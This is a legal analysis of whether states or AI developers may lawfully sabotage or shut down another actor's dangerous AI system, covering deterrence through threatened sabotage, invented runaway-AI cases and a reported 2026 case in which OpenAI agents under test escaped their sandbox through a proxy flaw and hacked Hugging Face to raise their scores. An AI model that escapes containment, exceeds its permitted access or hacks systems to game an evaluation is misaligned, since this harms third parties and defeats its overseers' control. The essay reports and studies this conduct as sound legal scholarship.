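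The most important disagreement is about timing. The Tallinn experts considered a peril imminent when the victim's last chance to prevent it is about to pass. Arimatsu and Schmitt accept this reasoning where reliable intelligence shows that a seriously harmful attack is coming and there are reasonable grounds to think there will be no later chance to prevent it. They rely on the International Court of Justice's remark in the Hungarian dam case that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.

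Schaller thinks this standard leaves governments too much room. Someone who finds foreign code in a power company's network may not know whether it is there to spy or to prepare an attack. The earlier a government acts, the harder it is to show that the harm was likely enough and that no other remedy would have worked. He also doubts that the last-chance test is part of customary law on necessity.

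Schaller has the better argument on timing, because an attack doesn't become more certain when the chance to stop it is running out. A government may have good reason to fear losing its last chance, but it still has to prove the danger separately.

His warning about escalation is harder to assess. When he wrote, he knew of no state that had invoked necessity after a cyber incident, so he had no record of such operations going wrong. By 2018, the United States had committed to "defending forward", which means disrupting attackers in foreign networks. If states will enter foreign computers anyway, publicly pleading necessity and presenting evidence may cause less misunderstanding than an unexplained intrusion. That benefit disappears if the acting state keeps the operation secret.

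The Tallinn experts also disagreed about whether necessity could cover a cyber operation serious enough to count as force. Some feared that excluding force would leave a victim helpless, because permanently disabling a system might qualify as force. Schaller rejects the necessity plea for any use of force. A state therefore takes much less legal risk by pausing or isolating a system than by destroying the machine.

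Schaller would like states to agree on procedures for such emergencies, starting from the 1969 convention on oil spills that followed the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. The convention covers consultation, notification, compensation and disputes. Lahmann (2020), in *“Hacking Back” by States and the Uneasy Place*, also considers customary necessity a problem for the rule of law and explores a treaty regime for cyber emergencies. He wants the regime to address the incentive that hacking back gives governments to keep software flaws secret so that they can exploit them, which leaves everyone else exposed. Japan's law already has some of the procedures Schaller favours, but approval takes place inside Japan, and officers normally notify the computer's administrator.

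## A state that disables another state's dangerous AI system

Japan's new law and the eight governments' statements on necessity concern computers that attackers are already using, whereas a March 2025 proposal concerns computers on which a rival country is building advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that powerful states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the American research organisation the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

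### The self-preservation argument and its critics

The prediction rests on each state's wish to survive. If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, every state is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it could develop weapons that overwhelm its competitors, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that other powers will disable the project before it is finished, whichever outcome they fear. They expect these powers to start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks. Some leaders might then consider missile strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes are probably unnecessary. A government that foresees this response should be deterred from trying to build superintelligence.

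They also suggest ways to make the standoff safer. Governments would explain in advance how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they did not have to rely on spies. The standoff is supposed to be temporary.

This is a theory of deterrence, and its threshold for sabotage is much lower than the law's. Under the theory, a project is likely to face sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". But a state that pleads necessity has to prove the peril, and a state that takes countermeasures has to prove the other side's breach.

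Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American policy research organisation RAND, object that the threat is itself aggressive. Their paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, calls it "unilateral and coercive" and warns that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act. They add that any race to superintelligence would create a danger of premature attacks, with or without their proposal.

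*Refining MAIM*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees that states would act but doubts that the threat of sabotage would work. It argues that nobody has defined the forbidden kind of development clearly enough for a foreign government to monitor it, and that sabotage would only delay a project because the developers can repair the damage. It also argues that the plan for inspections is circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a credible threat to obtain them.

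At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- China then sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
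- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 25 percent chance that the threat of sabotage restrains AI development. Wildeford is also sceptical that such threats would work, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a regime of threatened sabotage probably safer than an international arms race, but warns that countries could still build AI they cannot control.

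These replies are mostly about strategy, but some also matter legally. If nobody can observe the danger reliably, the acting state will struggle to prove it. Sabotage that brings only a short delay may also fail to protect the interest that supposedly justified it.

### Is building AI a wrong against other states?

A state does not breach international law merely by becoming much stronger than its rivals. The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself unless that state has accepted one. Existing law therefore does not support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that pursuing superintelligence in order to dominate "can be considered an act of war". They are describing how they expect norms to change.

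Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, consider whether the United States could lawfully use cyber sabotage to slow China's AI development. They summarise their analysis in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They find that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, because an intervention must coerce another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Without a breach by China, the United States has no right to take countermeasures.

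But the same high thresholds also favour the saboteur. Corn and Jensen think most cyber sabotage falls below the level of force, and that a carefully limited operation might not be coercive. An operation that is neither a use of force nor coercive, they argue, might break no rule and so need no defence. They stress that they are not recommending such operations.

Their argument fits quiet sabotage much better than it fits MAIM. They consider an operation more likely to be coercive if the saboteur intends to dictate the other state's actions. A government that secretly slows a project may only want to gain time, whereas one that announces it will keep disabling data centres until its rival accepts inspections is trying to dictate that rival's policy. Open warnings may make the standoff more stable, as the proposal's supporters hope, but they also make the sabotage look more like unlawful intervention.

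The argument also depends on the dispute about sovereignty in cyberspace. If any unauthorised access to foreign computers breaches sovereignty, as the African Union maintains, even the most careful operation is unlawful. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, thinks customary law is moving towards that view, partly because governments now regard AI models as national security assets. He points out that the United States has avoided a clear position on sovereignty to keep its freedom to operate in foreign networks. This leaves it without a clear legal basis for objecting when others enter its own AI systems. Using Corn and Jensen's reasoning to defend American sabotage in China would also strengthen China's defence if it did the same in the United States.

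A state cannot invoke self-defence against an AI project merely because the project is worrying. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015) uses the term *anticipatory* self-defence for cases where a state is virtually certain that an attack will happen and who will carry it out, when and where. A training run provides none of this certainty, since even if it succeeds, the government that controls the model still has to decide to attack someone. If the developer loses control of the model, there may be no state behind the resulting disaster.

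Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, sees a wider gap in international law, which he argues pays little attention to the period when states develop disruptive military technology and leaves the important decisions to defence contractors and military planners. He wants the law to address that stage directly. Until it does, the acting state has to find some other obligation that the target state has broken.

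### A possible duty to control dangerous AI

The most likely candidate is the duty of due diligence, because a private developer's conduct does not normally count as its government's. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the Partnership on AI, adds that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. But it says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow others to develop and deploy such agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to people and companies abroad, whether the agent malfunctioned or someone misused it. However, the article notes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and AI agents may behave unpredictably.

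Timing is a further problem, because under Article 14 a state would breach a duty to prevent a catastrophe only once the catastrophe occurred.

The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change offers a way round this. It does not deal with AI, but it explains in general terms how a duty of prevention works. States must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm as far as possible, according to a passage quoted by the University of Auckland. The duty arises from a risk of significant harm, and failing to act can be wrongful whether or not harm results, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law. If the same approach applied to AI, a government could breach its duty by ignoring a dangerous project, even before anyone was hurt. No court has yet extended the duty to AI.

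Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. They derive this obligation from the precautionary principle and the right to life together. Under the precautionary principle, which they argue is now a general principle of international law, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The right to life in human rights law obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

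Both steps can be challenged. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal meaning of the precautionary principle is disputed. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's territory or jurisdiction, so it is uncertain whether a government owes this duty to people on another continent. A duty to prevent AI from causing foreseeable harm across borders is a reasonable application of existing law, but a duty to regulate AI because it might cause extinction is still a scholarly proposal.

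It would also matter which states could enforce the duty. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole. If a similar duty applied to catastrophic AI, every government could demand that a negligent state comply. But lawyers still disagree about whether a state may take countermeasures against a breach that has not injured it. This matters for a country that only fears the next model, because it may not count as injured, whereas a country whose hospitals a runaway system has disrupted clearly would.

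### Two dangers and two responses

Recent incidents make a runaway system easier to imagine. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The following two cases are invented. No court has decided a similar case, so the results are inferences from the general rules. In the first case, an AI system built by a company in the target state is spreading through networks in a dozen countries and has begun to disrupt hospitals in the acting state. The system is controlled from the company's data centre. In the second case, no harm has occurred yet, but the same company is training a more capable model. The acting state's intelligence service fears that in about six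 months the model will be able to improve itself and nobody will be able to control it.

In either case, the acting state can remotely shut down the data centre's computers, which the company can later restart, or destroy the building with a missile.

The missile is the easier response to classify. It is a use of force however dangerous the AI system is, and the acting state has neither Security Council authorisation nor an armed attack to defend against. It also begins a war in the legal sense. According to Just Security, Iran started an international armed conflict with both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain when it bombed data centres there in 2026. The target state could probably use force in self-defence.

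A remote shutdown is probably a breach of sovereignty, although Britain does not accept that there is a rule against such breaches, and other Western governments might consider a temporary shutdown too minor to count as one. It is very unlikely to count as force. William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, makes the related point in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) that a state does not use or threaten force merely by taking non-forcible steps to limit another state's ability to use AI-enabled force against it.

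The missile strike can never be a countermeasure, because Article 50 excludes force. Shutting down the spreading system might be one if the target government knew about the system and did nothing, because that government would have breached its duty of due diligence and injured the acting state. The acting state would first have to demand that the government stop the system. The legal difficulty is that a countermeasure should induce the other government to comply, whereas the shutdown stops the system directly. The acting state could reduce this difficulty by offering to let the computers restart once the target government had taken control of them.

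For the training run, countermeasures depend on the other state having a duty to regulate it, and that duty may not exist. Even if it does, the acting state has not yet been harmed, and Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury suffered. A brief shutdown of one facility might be proportionate to the government's neglect, but months of interference would be hard to defend.

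Necessity best fits the shutdown of the spreading system. The peril is already present, people's lives are at stake, and the shutdown does limited damage. The plea would still fail if the target government was able and willing to turn off the computers in time. It would also fail if the system no longer needed the data centre, because the shutdown would then not stop the spread. The data centre may also host other services. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that some banks in the Emirates had outages after the attacks there, and that a fire at a French data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. If the shutdown cut off emergency services in the target state, it could seriously impair that state's essential interests.

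A plea of necessity would probably fail for a missile strike, even one against the spreading system, because a less harmful method was available and lawyers doubt that necessity can ever cover such force. Against the training run, the plea is likely to fail even for the remote shutdown, because necessity requires that the peril be imminent and that the state have no other way to prevent it.

If no defence succeeds, the damage mostly determines the remedy. Suppose the shutdown lasts four days and costs the company 8 million euros in lost business, but the target state's regulator would have closed the data centre after one day anyway. The breach then caused only the first day's loss of 2 million euros. A tribunal might reduce the compensation further if the company had carelessly released the system. It could treat a declaration of the breach as sufficient satisfaction for the intrusion itself,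 as in the Corfu Channel case.

The acting state might also claim compensation for the damage to its hospitals and deduct it from what it owed. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that legal scholars and institutions have done little to settle who should pay for AI harm that crosses borders, so neither state could predict the net amount owed.

The acting state might also owe little for shutting down the training run, whether or not the shutdown prevented a catastrophe, because tribunals are reluctant to compensate speculative lost profits and nobody can say what an unfinished model would have earned. It would owe much more for a missile strike, because it would have to pay for the building and compensate for anyone it killed.

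| Danger and response | Breach? | Countermeasure? | Necessity? | Reduced remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading system, remote shutdown | Probably, though governments disagree | Arguable if the target government neglected the danger | The strongest case, if that government cannot or will not stop the system in time | Likely: a declaration and modest compensation |
| Spreading system, missile strike | Yes, a use of force | No | Very unlikely | Small: perhaps a deduction for the company's negligence |
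| Training run, remote shutdown | Probably, and more clearly if it aims to dictate AI policy | Only if a duty to regulate AI exists and the target state broke it | Probably not, because the peril is too uncertain and talks are possible | Possible, because the damage is temporary and lost profits are speculative |
| Training run, missile strike | Yes, a use of force | No | No | Very unlikely |

### Imminence when experts disagree

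A state that wanted to stop another state's training run would have to prove a grave and imminent peril from an AI system that does not yet exist. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, Hungary failed to prove such a peril from its dam project because the science was uncertain. The International Law Commission's test is slightly more lenient, but it still requires evidence that clearly establishes the peril.

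Scientists disagree about the dangers of AI much more than about those of most dams. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is enough to make fear of such a catastrophe reasonable, but it does not show that any particular training run will cause one, or when.

To get from the training run to a disaster, several things have to happen. Suppose an adviser estimates a 50 percent chance that the model will be able to improve itself, a 20 percent chance that the company will then lose control of it, and a 50 percent chance that nobody will stop it in time. The combined risk is 5 percent:

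0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

A 5 percent chance of millions of deaths is grave, and a tribunal could in principle treat a well-proven risk of that size as a peril. Engineers can examine a cracked dam and compare it with dams that have failed, but the adviser's three numbers are all guesses about events with no close precedent. If another adviser made each number a tenth as large, the estimated risk would fall to 1 in 20,000, and a tribunal would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

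The precautionary principle may require the target state to regulate the company despite uncertainty about the danger. But it does not help the acting state plead necessity, because Article 25 requires an established peril before a state may override another state's rights. The same evidence could therefore be enough to oblige the target state to regulate but too weak to justify another state's intervention. For a feared training run, countermeasures against a negligent government may be a more promising argument than necessity, although the duty to regulate is itself uncertain.

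A foreign government may also be unable to see what the company is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe reliably than the MAIM paper acknowledges. According to MIRI's essay, even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can become considerably more capable after training.

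Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a clearer line, at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They say most projections allow months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. If they are right, and a spy could prove that the process had begun, it would be much easier to call the peril imminent. MIRI replies in its essay that this is the last point at which anyone could react, and prefers a much earlier line, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computers in large data centres.

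Those earlier signs are easier to observe but are weaker evidence of imminent peril, because a chip factory or a new data centre may never produce anything dangerous. A government that waits for better evidence may lose its last chance to act safely, but, as with foreign code in a power network, losing that chance doesn't make the danger more certain.

The acting state's case also depends on which danger it fears. Losing control of an AI system resembles a dam failing, since it could happen without anyone intending it. If the state instead fears that a rival will keep control of the system and become dominant, the harm depends on what the rival later decides to do. Losing a technological lead is not a peril under Article 25. If it were, any government could use the article to justify sabotaging a competitor that was catching up.

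### Is sabotage the only way?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The two countries were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

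If the two governments had a working channel and a dangerous system were already spreading, the acting state would have to use the channel before interfering with the data centre, because the other government might be able to stop the system within the hour. If the other government did not reply or refused to help, the plea of necessity would be stronger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the government receiving a warning may know less about the incident than the one sending it.

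For the training run, six months is long enough to negotiate. The acting state could ask for inspections, propose a joint pause or bring the matter to the Security Council. It could also stop selling chips to the target state, unless a treaty required it to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to lead to inspections, so they cannot easily claim that sabotage is the only way to learn what a rival is doing.

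A state can also use talks to stall. If the company keeps training its model while diplomats argue about the agenda, negotiation will not prevent the danger. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it is costly, but one that cannot work in time is not really available. The acting state's argument would be much stronger if it had proposed a specific inspection by a set date and the other side had refused.

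A target state's refusal to cooperate might also be unlawful. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) explains that the Court recognised a customary duty to cooperate in good faith on climate change, including by sharing information. If a comparable duty applied to catastrophic AI, a target state that rejected every request for information would breach it, which could justify countermeasures. The acting state would have the same duty, so it could not refuse serious talks and then claim that it had no alternative.

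RAND researchers have proposed other alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making a country's AI industry and infrastructure more resilient. A state that can protect itself at home does not need to break into a foreign data centre. This is a good answer to the fear that a rival will gain an advantage for a few years, but stronger defences at home might not stop a system that nobody can control.

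Even if the acting state had no alternative to sabotage, it would have to show that sabotage would work. Suppose the company could resume training three weeks after the shutdown. That delay might be valuable if the two governments were close to an agreement. Otherwise the acting state would have to repeat the shutdown indefinitely, and a tribunal would find it hard to see repeated shutdowns as an emergency measure.

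### When the acting state is racing too

The states most able to sabotage a rival's AI project are mostly building advanced AI themselves. This weakens their plea of necessity, because a state cannot invoke necessity if it contributed substantially to the peril. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition could push officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI, because falling behind seems worse. If the target state rushed because the acting state was rushing, both helped create the peril.

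The acting state could reply that its rival would have built the model anyway. A tribunal would then have to decide what the rival would have done without a competitor, which is even harder to determine than the causes of Argentina's economic crisis, about which two tribunals disagreed. The acting state would have a better reply in the case of the spreading system, because a company's careless release of one product may have little to do with the race.

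The acting state's evidence is also less convincing if it is racing to build similar AI itself. If it tells a court that training such a model endangers humanity while its own companies are training a similar one, the judges may conclude that it mainly fears falling behind. It could try to show that its own safety measures were much better, but it would then have to open its projects to scrutiny.

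Delaney thinks that if a state sabotaged a rival's AI while racing to build its own, the rival would probably escalate. He also expects that a government frightened enough to sabotage a rival would be willing to slow its own development if the rival did the same. A state that had already paused its comparable projects and invited inspectors would have a much stronger legal argument that it was protecting everyone. But it would still have contributed to the race before the pause, and the wording of Article 25 makes no exception for a state that later stops.

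A country without a leading AI industry would have contributed little to the race and would avoid most of these objections, but it might have a different motive for sabotage. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Such a state would still have to prove that it feared a catastrophe and not just its own decline.

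The law of countermeasures has no equivalent rule against a state that contributed to the situation. But if states must regulate dangerous AI, both competitors have that duty. Each could accuse the other of neglecting it and shut down the other's data centres in response. A state whose accusation was wrong would owe reparation.

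## An AI developer that disables another actor's system

Another AI company may notice a dangerous system before any government does. Suppose the spreading system from the earlier example is disrupting hospitals in a dozen countries. Engineers at a competing developer abroad find a flaw that lets them log in to the data centre and shut it down. They do so without asking anyone, and the data centre's owner loses 8 million euros in business over four days.

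The developer cannot plead necessity under Article 25 or call the shutdown a countermeasure, because only states can use these defences. The International Law Commission (2001) wrote that the Articles "deal only with the responsibility of States". The defences suspend obligations such as the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, which companies do not owe. International law mainly binds states, though a few of its rules, such as the ban on war crimes, bind individuals. Just Security describes companies as not bound by international law. The developer has probably broken national computer-crime law instead, and Article 25 is not a defence to prosecution or to a claim for damages.

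### When the shutdown counts as a state's act

If the developer's conduct is attributable to its home state, the shutdown counts as that state's act. The state then owes reparation unless it has a defence, but it can plead necessity, which the company could not. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) explains how the rules on attribution apply to private hackers and companies.

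Article 5 covers a company that the state's law empowers to exercise *governmental authority*, when the company is using that authority. The International Law Commission's example is a security firm that guards a prison under contract and may detain and discipline inmates. Chen and colleagues give the example of a security company contracted for national cyber defence. The power can come from a statute, an executive order or a contract, but it must be a public power, so an ordinary contract to supply the government with AI models would not be enough.

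A state is responsible under Article 5 even if the developer exceeds its authority. For example, if a contract lets the developer pause dangerous foreign systems and its engineers wipe the servers instead, the home state is still responsible.

Article 8 covers a company without public powers that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. An official who asks the developer to shut down a particular data centre has given an instruction, even if he leaves the details to its engineers. But if the engineers go beyond what he asked, their additional acts are not attributable to the state. A government that wants to limit its responsibility therefore has some reason to prefer an informal request to a formal grant of power.

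Control is harder to prove because most lawyers require *effective control* over the specific operation, including the power to stop it. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice refused to attribute all of the rebels' acts to the United States, even though the United States had financed and equipped them. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. Some lawyers think this test would suit cyber operations, which governments often conduct through deniable intermediaries, but Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the law has changed. Under Article 8, a government is not responsible for a hack merely because it funded the hackers, gave them tools or tolerated what they did.

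The third route, under Article 11, makes a state responsible for private conduct that it later *acknowledges and adopts* as its own. The standard example is the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Militants seized the embassy on their own initiative, but Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to maintain it. The Court treated the occupation as an act of Iran from then on. According to Chen and colleagues, adoption has to be clear and explicit and come from the highest level of government. A minister's statement that he is glad somebody shut the system down would not meet this test.

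If the home state adopted the developer's act as its own, it could plead necessity, but the plea would still depend on the facts at the time of the shutdown. If the engineers never telephoned the data centre's owner, the home state would have to explain why a call would not have worked. A countermeasure would be even harder to establish, because nobody had called on the target state to end a breach before the shutdown. The home state would also be accepting responsibility for an operation it had not planned, so it would probably adopt the act only if the evidence of danger was very strong.

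Attributing a company's act to a state makes that state answerable to the target state, but does not necessarily protect the company or its engineers in foreign courts. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, argued that it was immune from a lawsuit by WhatsApp because it had acted for foreign governments. An American appeals court rejected this argument in 2021. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million, which the judge then cut to roughly $4 million. A developer that works for its government should therefore make sure its contract states who pays if the target's owner sues.

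### If the company acted alone

If none of these routes applies, the home state is not responsible for the shutdown itself, but it still owes due diligence. It could breach that duty if it knew of the developer's plan and took no reasonable steps to stop it. If the developer still has access to the data centre, the state has to act once it finds out.

It is less clear whether the home state also has to punish the developer. In the Janes case of 1925, a claims commission held Mexico liable for failing to pursue and catch a man who had killed an American mine manager there, though not for the murder itself. The killing took place on Mexican soil, so the case doesn't directly settle what a state owes when a company hacks a computer abroad. But it suggests that a government can incur responsibility by being too lenient with someone who has injured foreigners. If the home state decides not to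 prosecute, it would be safer to investigate openly and give reasons than to ignore the matter.

The developer faces the criminal law of at least two countries. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, including many abroad, and most other countries have similar laws. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that such laws may not distinguish defensive from offensive access. An organisation that broke in to protect itself would have to rely on prosecutors choosing not to charge it.

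Vaughan Lowe preferred this arrangement for the driver speeding to hospital, with the prohibition left intact and an official showing mercy afterwards. Mishcon de Reya points out that mercy is not guaranteed, and that a malicious hacker could pose as someone protecting others. The developer would also need mercy from every country with jurisdiction, because if its home prosecutor drops the case, the prosecutor where the data centre is can still bring one.

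That second prosecutor may ask for the engineers' extradition. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and breaking into a computer normally is. Some states, including Germany, generally do not extradite their own citizens to countries outside the European Union, while the United States does extradite Americans. A friendly government can refuse a request, but the engineers would then have to be careful about travelling to countries that might grant one. The data centre's owner can also sue for its 8 million euros without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

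### Necessity in American and German courts

National law has its own necessity defences, which a company or its employees can raise. But the rules differ a good deal between countries, and a defence accepted in one doesn't bind courts in another.

American federal law has no general statute on necessity. In a 2001 case about a cannabis cooperative, the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise the defence at all when a statute doesn't provide for it. Lower courts that do consider it generally require four things:

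- the defendant chose the lesser of two evils
- he acted to prevent imminent harm
- he reasonably expected his act to prevent that harm directly
- he had no legal alternative

In 1991 a federal appeals court applied these conditions and denied the defence to protesters who had obstructed a tax office in Arizona over American policy in El Salvador, because blocking the office could not itself change that policy. The developer has a stronger case on this point, since shutting down the computers stops the danger directly, as long as the system has not copied itself elsewhere. The developer's case is weakest on the last condition, because the defence fails if the developer could have called the data centre's owner or the FBI in time.

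Germany's criminal code includes the defence and separates justification from excuse much as J. L. Austin did. Under section 34, an act is lawful if it averts a present danger that the person could not otherwise avert, the interest he protects substantially outweighs the one he harms, and the act is an appropriate means. He may act to protect strangers, including hospital patients. Section 35 only excuses the act, and applies when someone acts to protect his own life, health or freedom, or that of a person close to him, so it would rarely help an engineer who acted to protect patients he did not know.

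German courts can treat a danger as present even if the harm will come later, as long as someone has to act now to prevent it. This is more generous than the usual reading of Article 25. But German law also requires the act to be an appropriate means, which German lawyers generally take to exclude private action where the law provides an official procedure for dealing with the danger. An engineer would therefore need to show that the police or a court could not have acted in time.

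Germany's civil code also settles whether someone with a valid defence has to pay compensation, which Article 27 leaves open. Under section 228, a person who damages the thing causing the danger owes no compensation if the damage was necessary and proportionate and he was not to blame for the danger. Under section 904, a person who damages something else to avert a much greater harm has to compensate its owner. If a court applied these rules to computers, the developer could disable the servers running the dangerous system without paying. If it disabled an innocent company's router to cut those servers off, it would have to compensate that company.

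Neither country's defence is well suited to a company disabling a training run that might become dangerous in six months. The company would struggle to prove a present or imminent danger, and it would have plenty of time to alert a government.

### What Hugging Face could have done to the attackers

Hugging Face was a victim that had to decide how to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had left off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. Mishcon de Reya explains that the test environment had no internet access except through a proxy that downloaded software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get data that would improve their scores. Nobody had told them to attack it. The attack took hours and would have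 taken a skilled human a couple of weeks, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, blaming an outside AI agent. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible, and has been in contact with law enforcement.

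Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that his company would not take legal action for the time being and that American law needed to change (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). But Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

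During the attack, Hugging Face could lawfully do almost anything on its own systems. It could cut connections, cancel stolen passwords, delete programs the agents had installed and plant decoy files. American law traditionally barred private companies from flooding an attacker's servers with traffic, sending malware back or secretly entering the attacker's network, according to Mondaq's *License To Hack?*.

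Hugging Face could have placed an instruction in its own files for any AI agent reading them to stop. This defence is harder to classify because Hugging Face would have written only on its own servers, but might have changed what a program did on someone else's. American law makes it a crime to knowingly transmit code or commands in order to damage another person's computer. An instruction to stop would probably not count as damage, but an instruction to erase the computer the agent was running on might. No court seems to have decided such a case.

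Hugging Face would almost certainly have committed a crime if it had broken into the test machines to switch the agents off. A plea of necessity would have been weak, because the company could disconnect its own servers and call the police. It also disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI identified itself as the source. If it had acted on a guess, it might have disabled the wrong company's computers. The plea would be more plausible for a hospital that knew exactly which servers were interfering with its ventilators and could not reach anyone able to stop them.

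The law can treat the rescuer more harshly than the company that caused the danger. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that a criminal case over the attack was unlikely to succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic British hacking offence requires an intention to obtain unauthorised access, which OpenAI apparently did not have. An engineer who broke into OpenAI's servers to end the attack would have had that intention whatever his motive, though his motive could matter to the prosecutor or at sentencing.

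A civil claim against OpenAI is more promising, because a claimant might only have to prove negligence. The non-profit group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation, and it does not seek damages. Hugging Face is not a party, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The complaint relies partly on a California law, AB 316, which bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. A developer would also be barred from using this defence if it sent an AI agent to shut down a rival's system and the agent damaged a third company's system.

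The complaint also lists an attack by OpenAI's agents on Australian government websites. If an Australian agency had responded by disabling the agents' servers in the United States, Australia could have pleaded necessity. The plea would have failed, though, if OpenAI or the American government could have stopped the agents in time. Hugging Face could not have pleaded necessity under international law, even if it had been defending its computers against the same agents.

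### Court orders and work for the government

A company that wants to do more than defend its own network can ask a court for permission. Microsoft has done this against botnets for years through civil lawsuits based on its intellectual property rights, according to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026). It took down the Rustock botnet this way in 2011. A judge can grant a temporary order before the botnet's operators know about the case, so the company can still surprise them.

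Judges who hear only one side can make mistakes. IR Global notes that Microsoft's 2013 operation against another botnet, Citadel, drew criticism for harming innocent third parties. In 2014 a court let Microsoft take control of more than twenty web domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service some criminals used. Many of No-IP's legitimate customers lost their connections, and Microsoft returned the domains within days. Unlike a victim of secret hacking back, No-IP at least knew who had taken its domains and which court to complain to.

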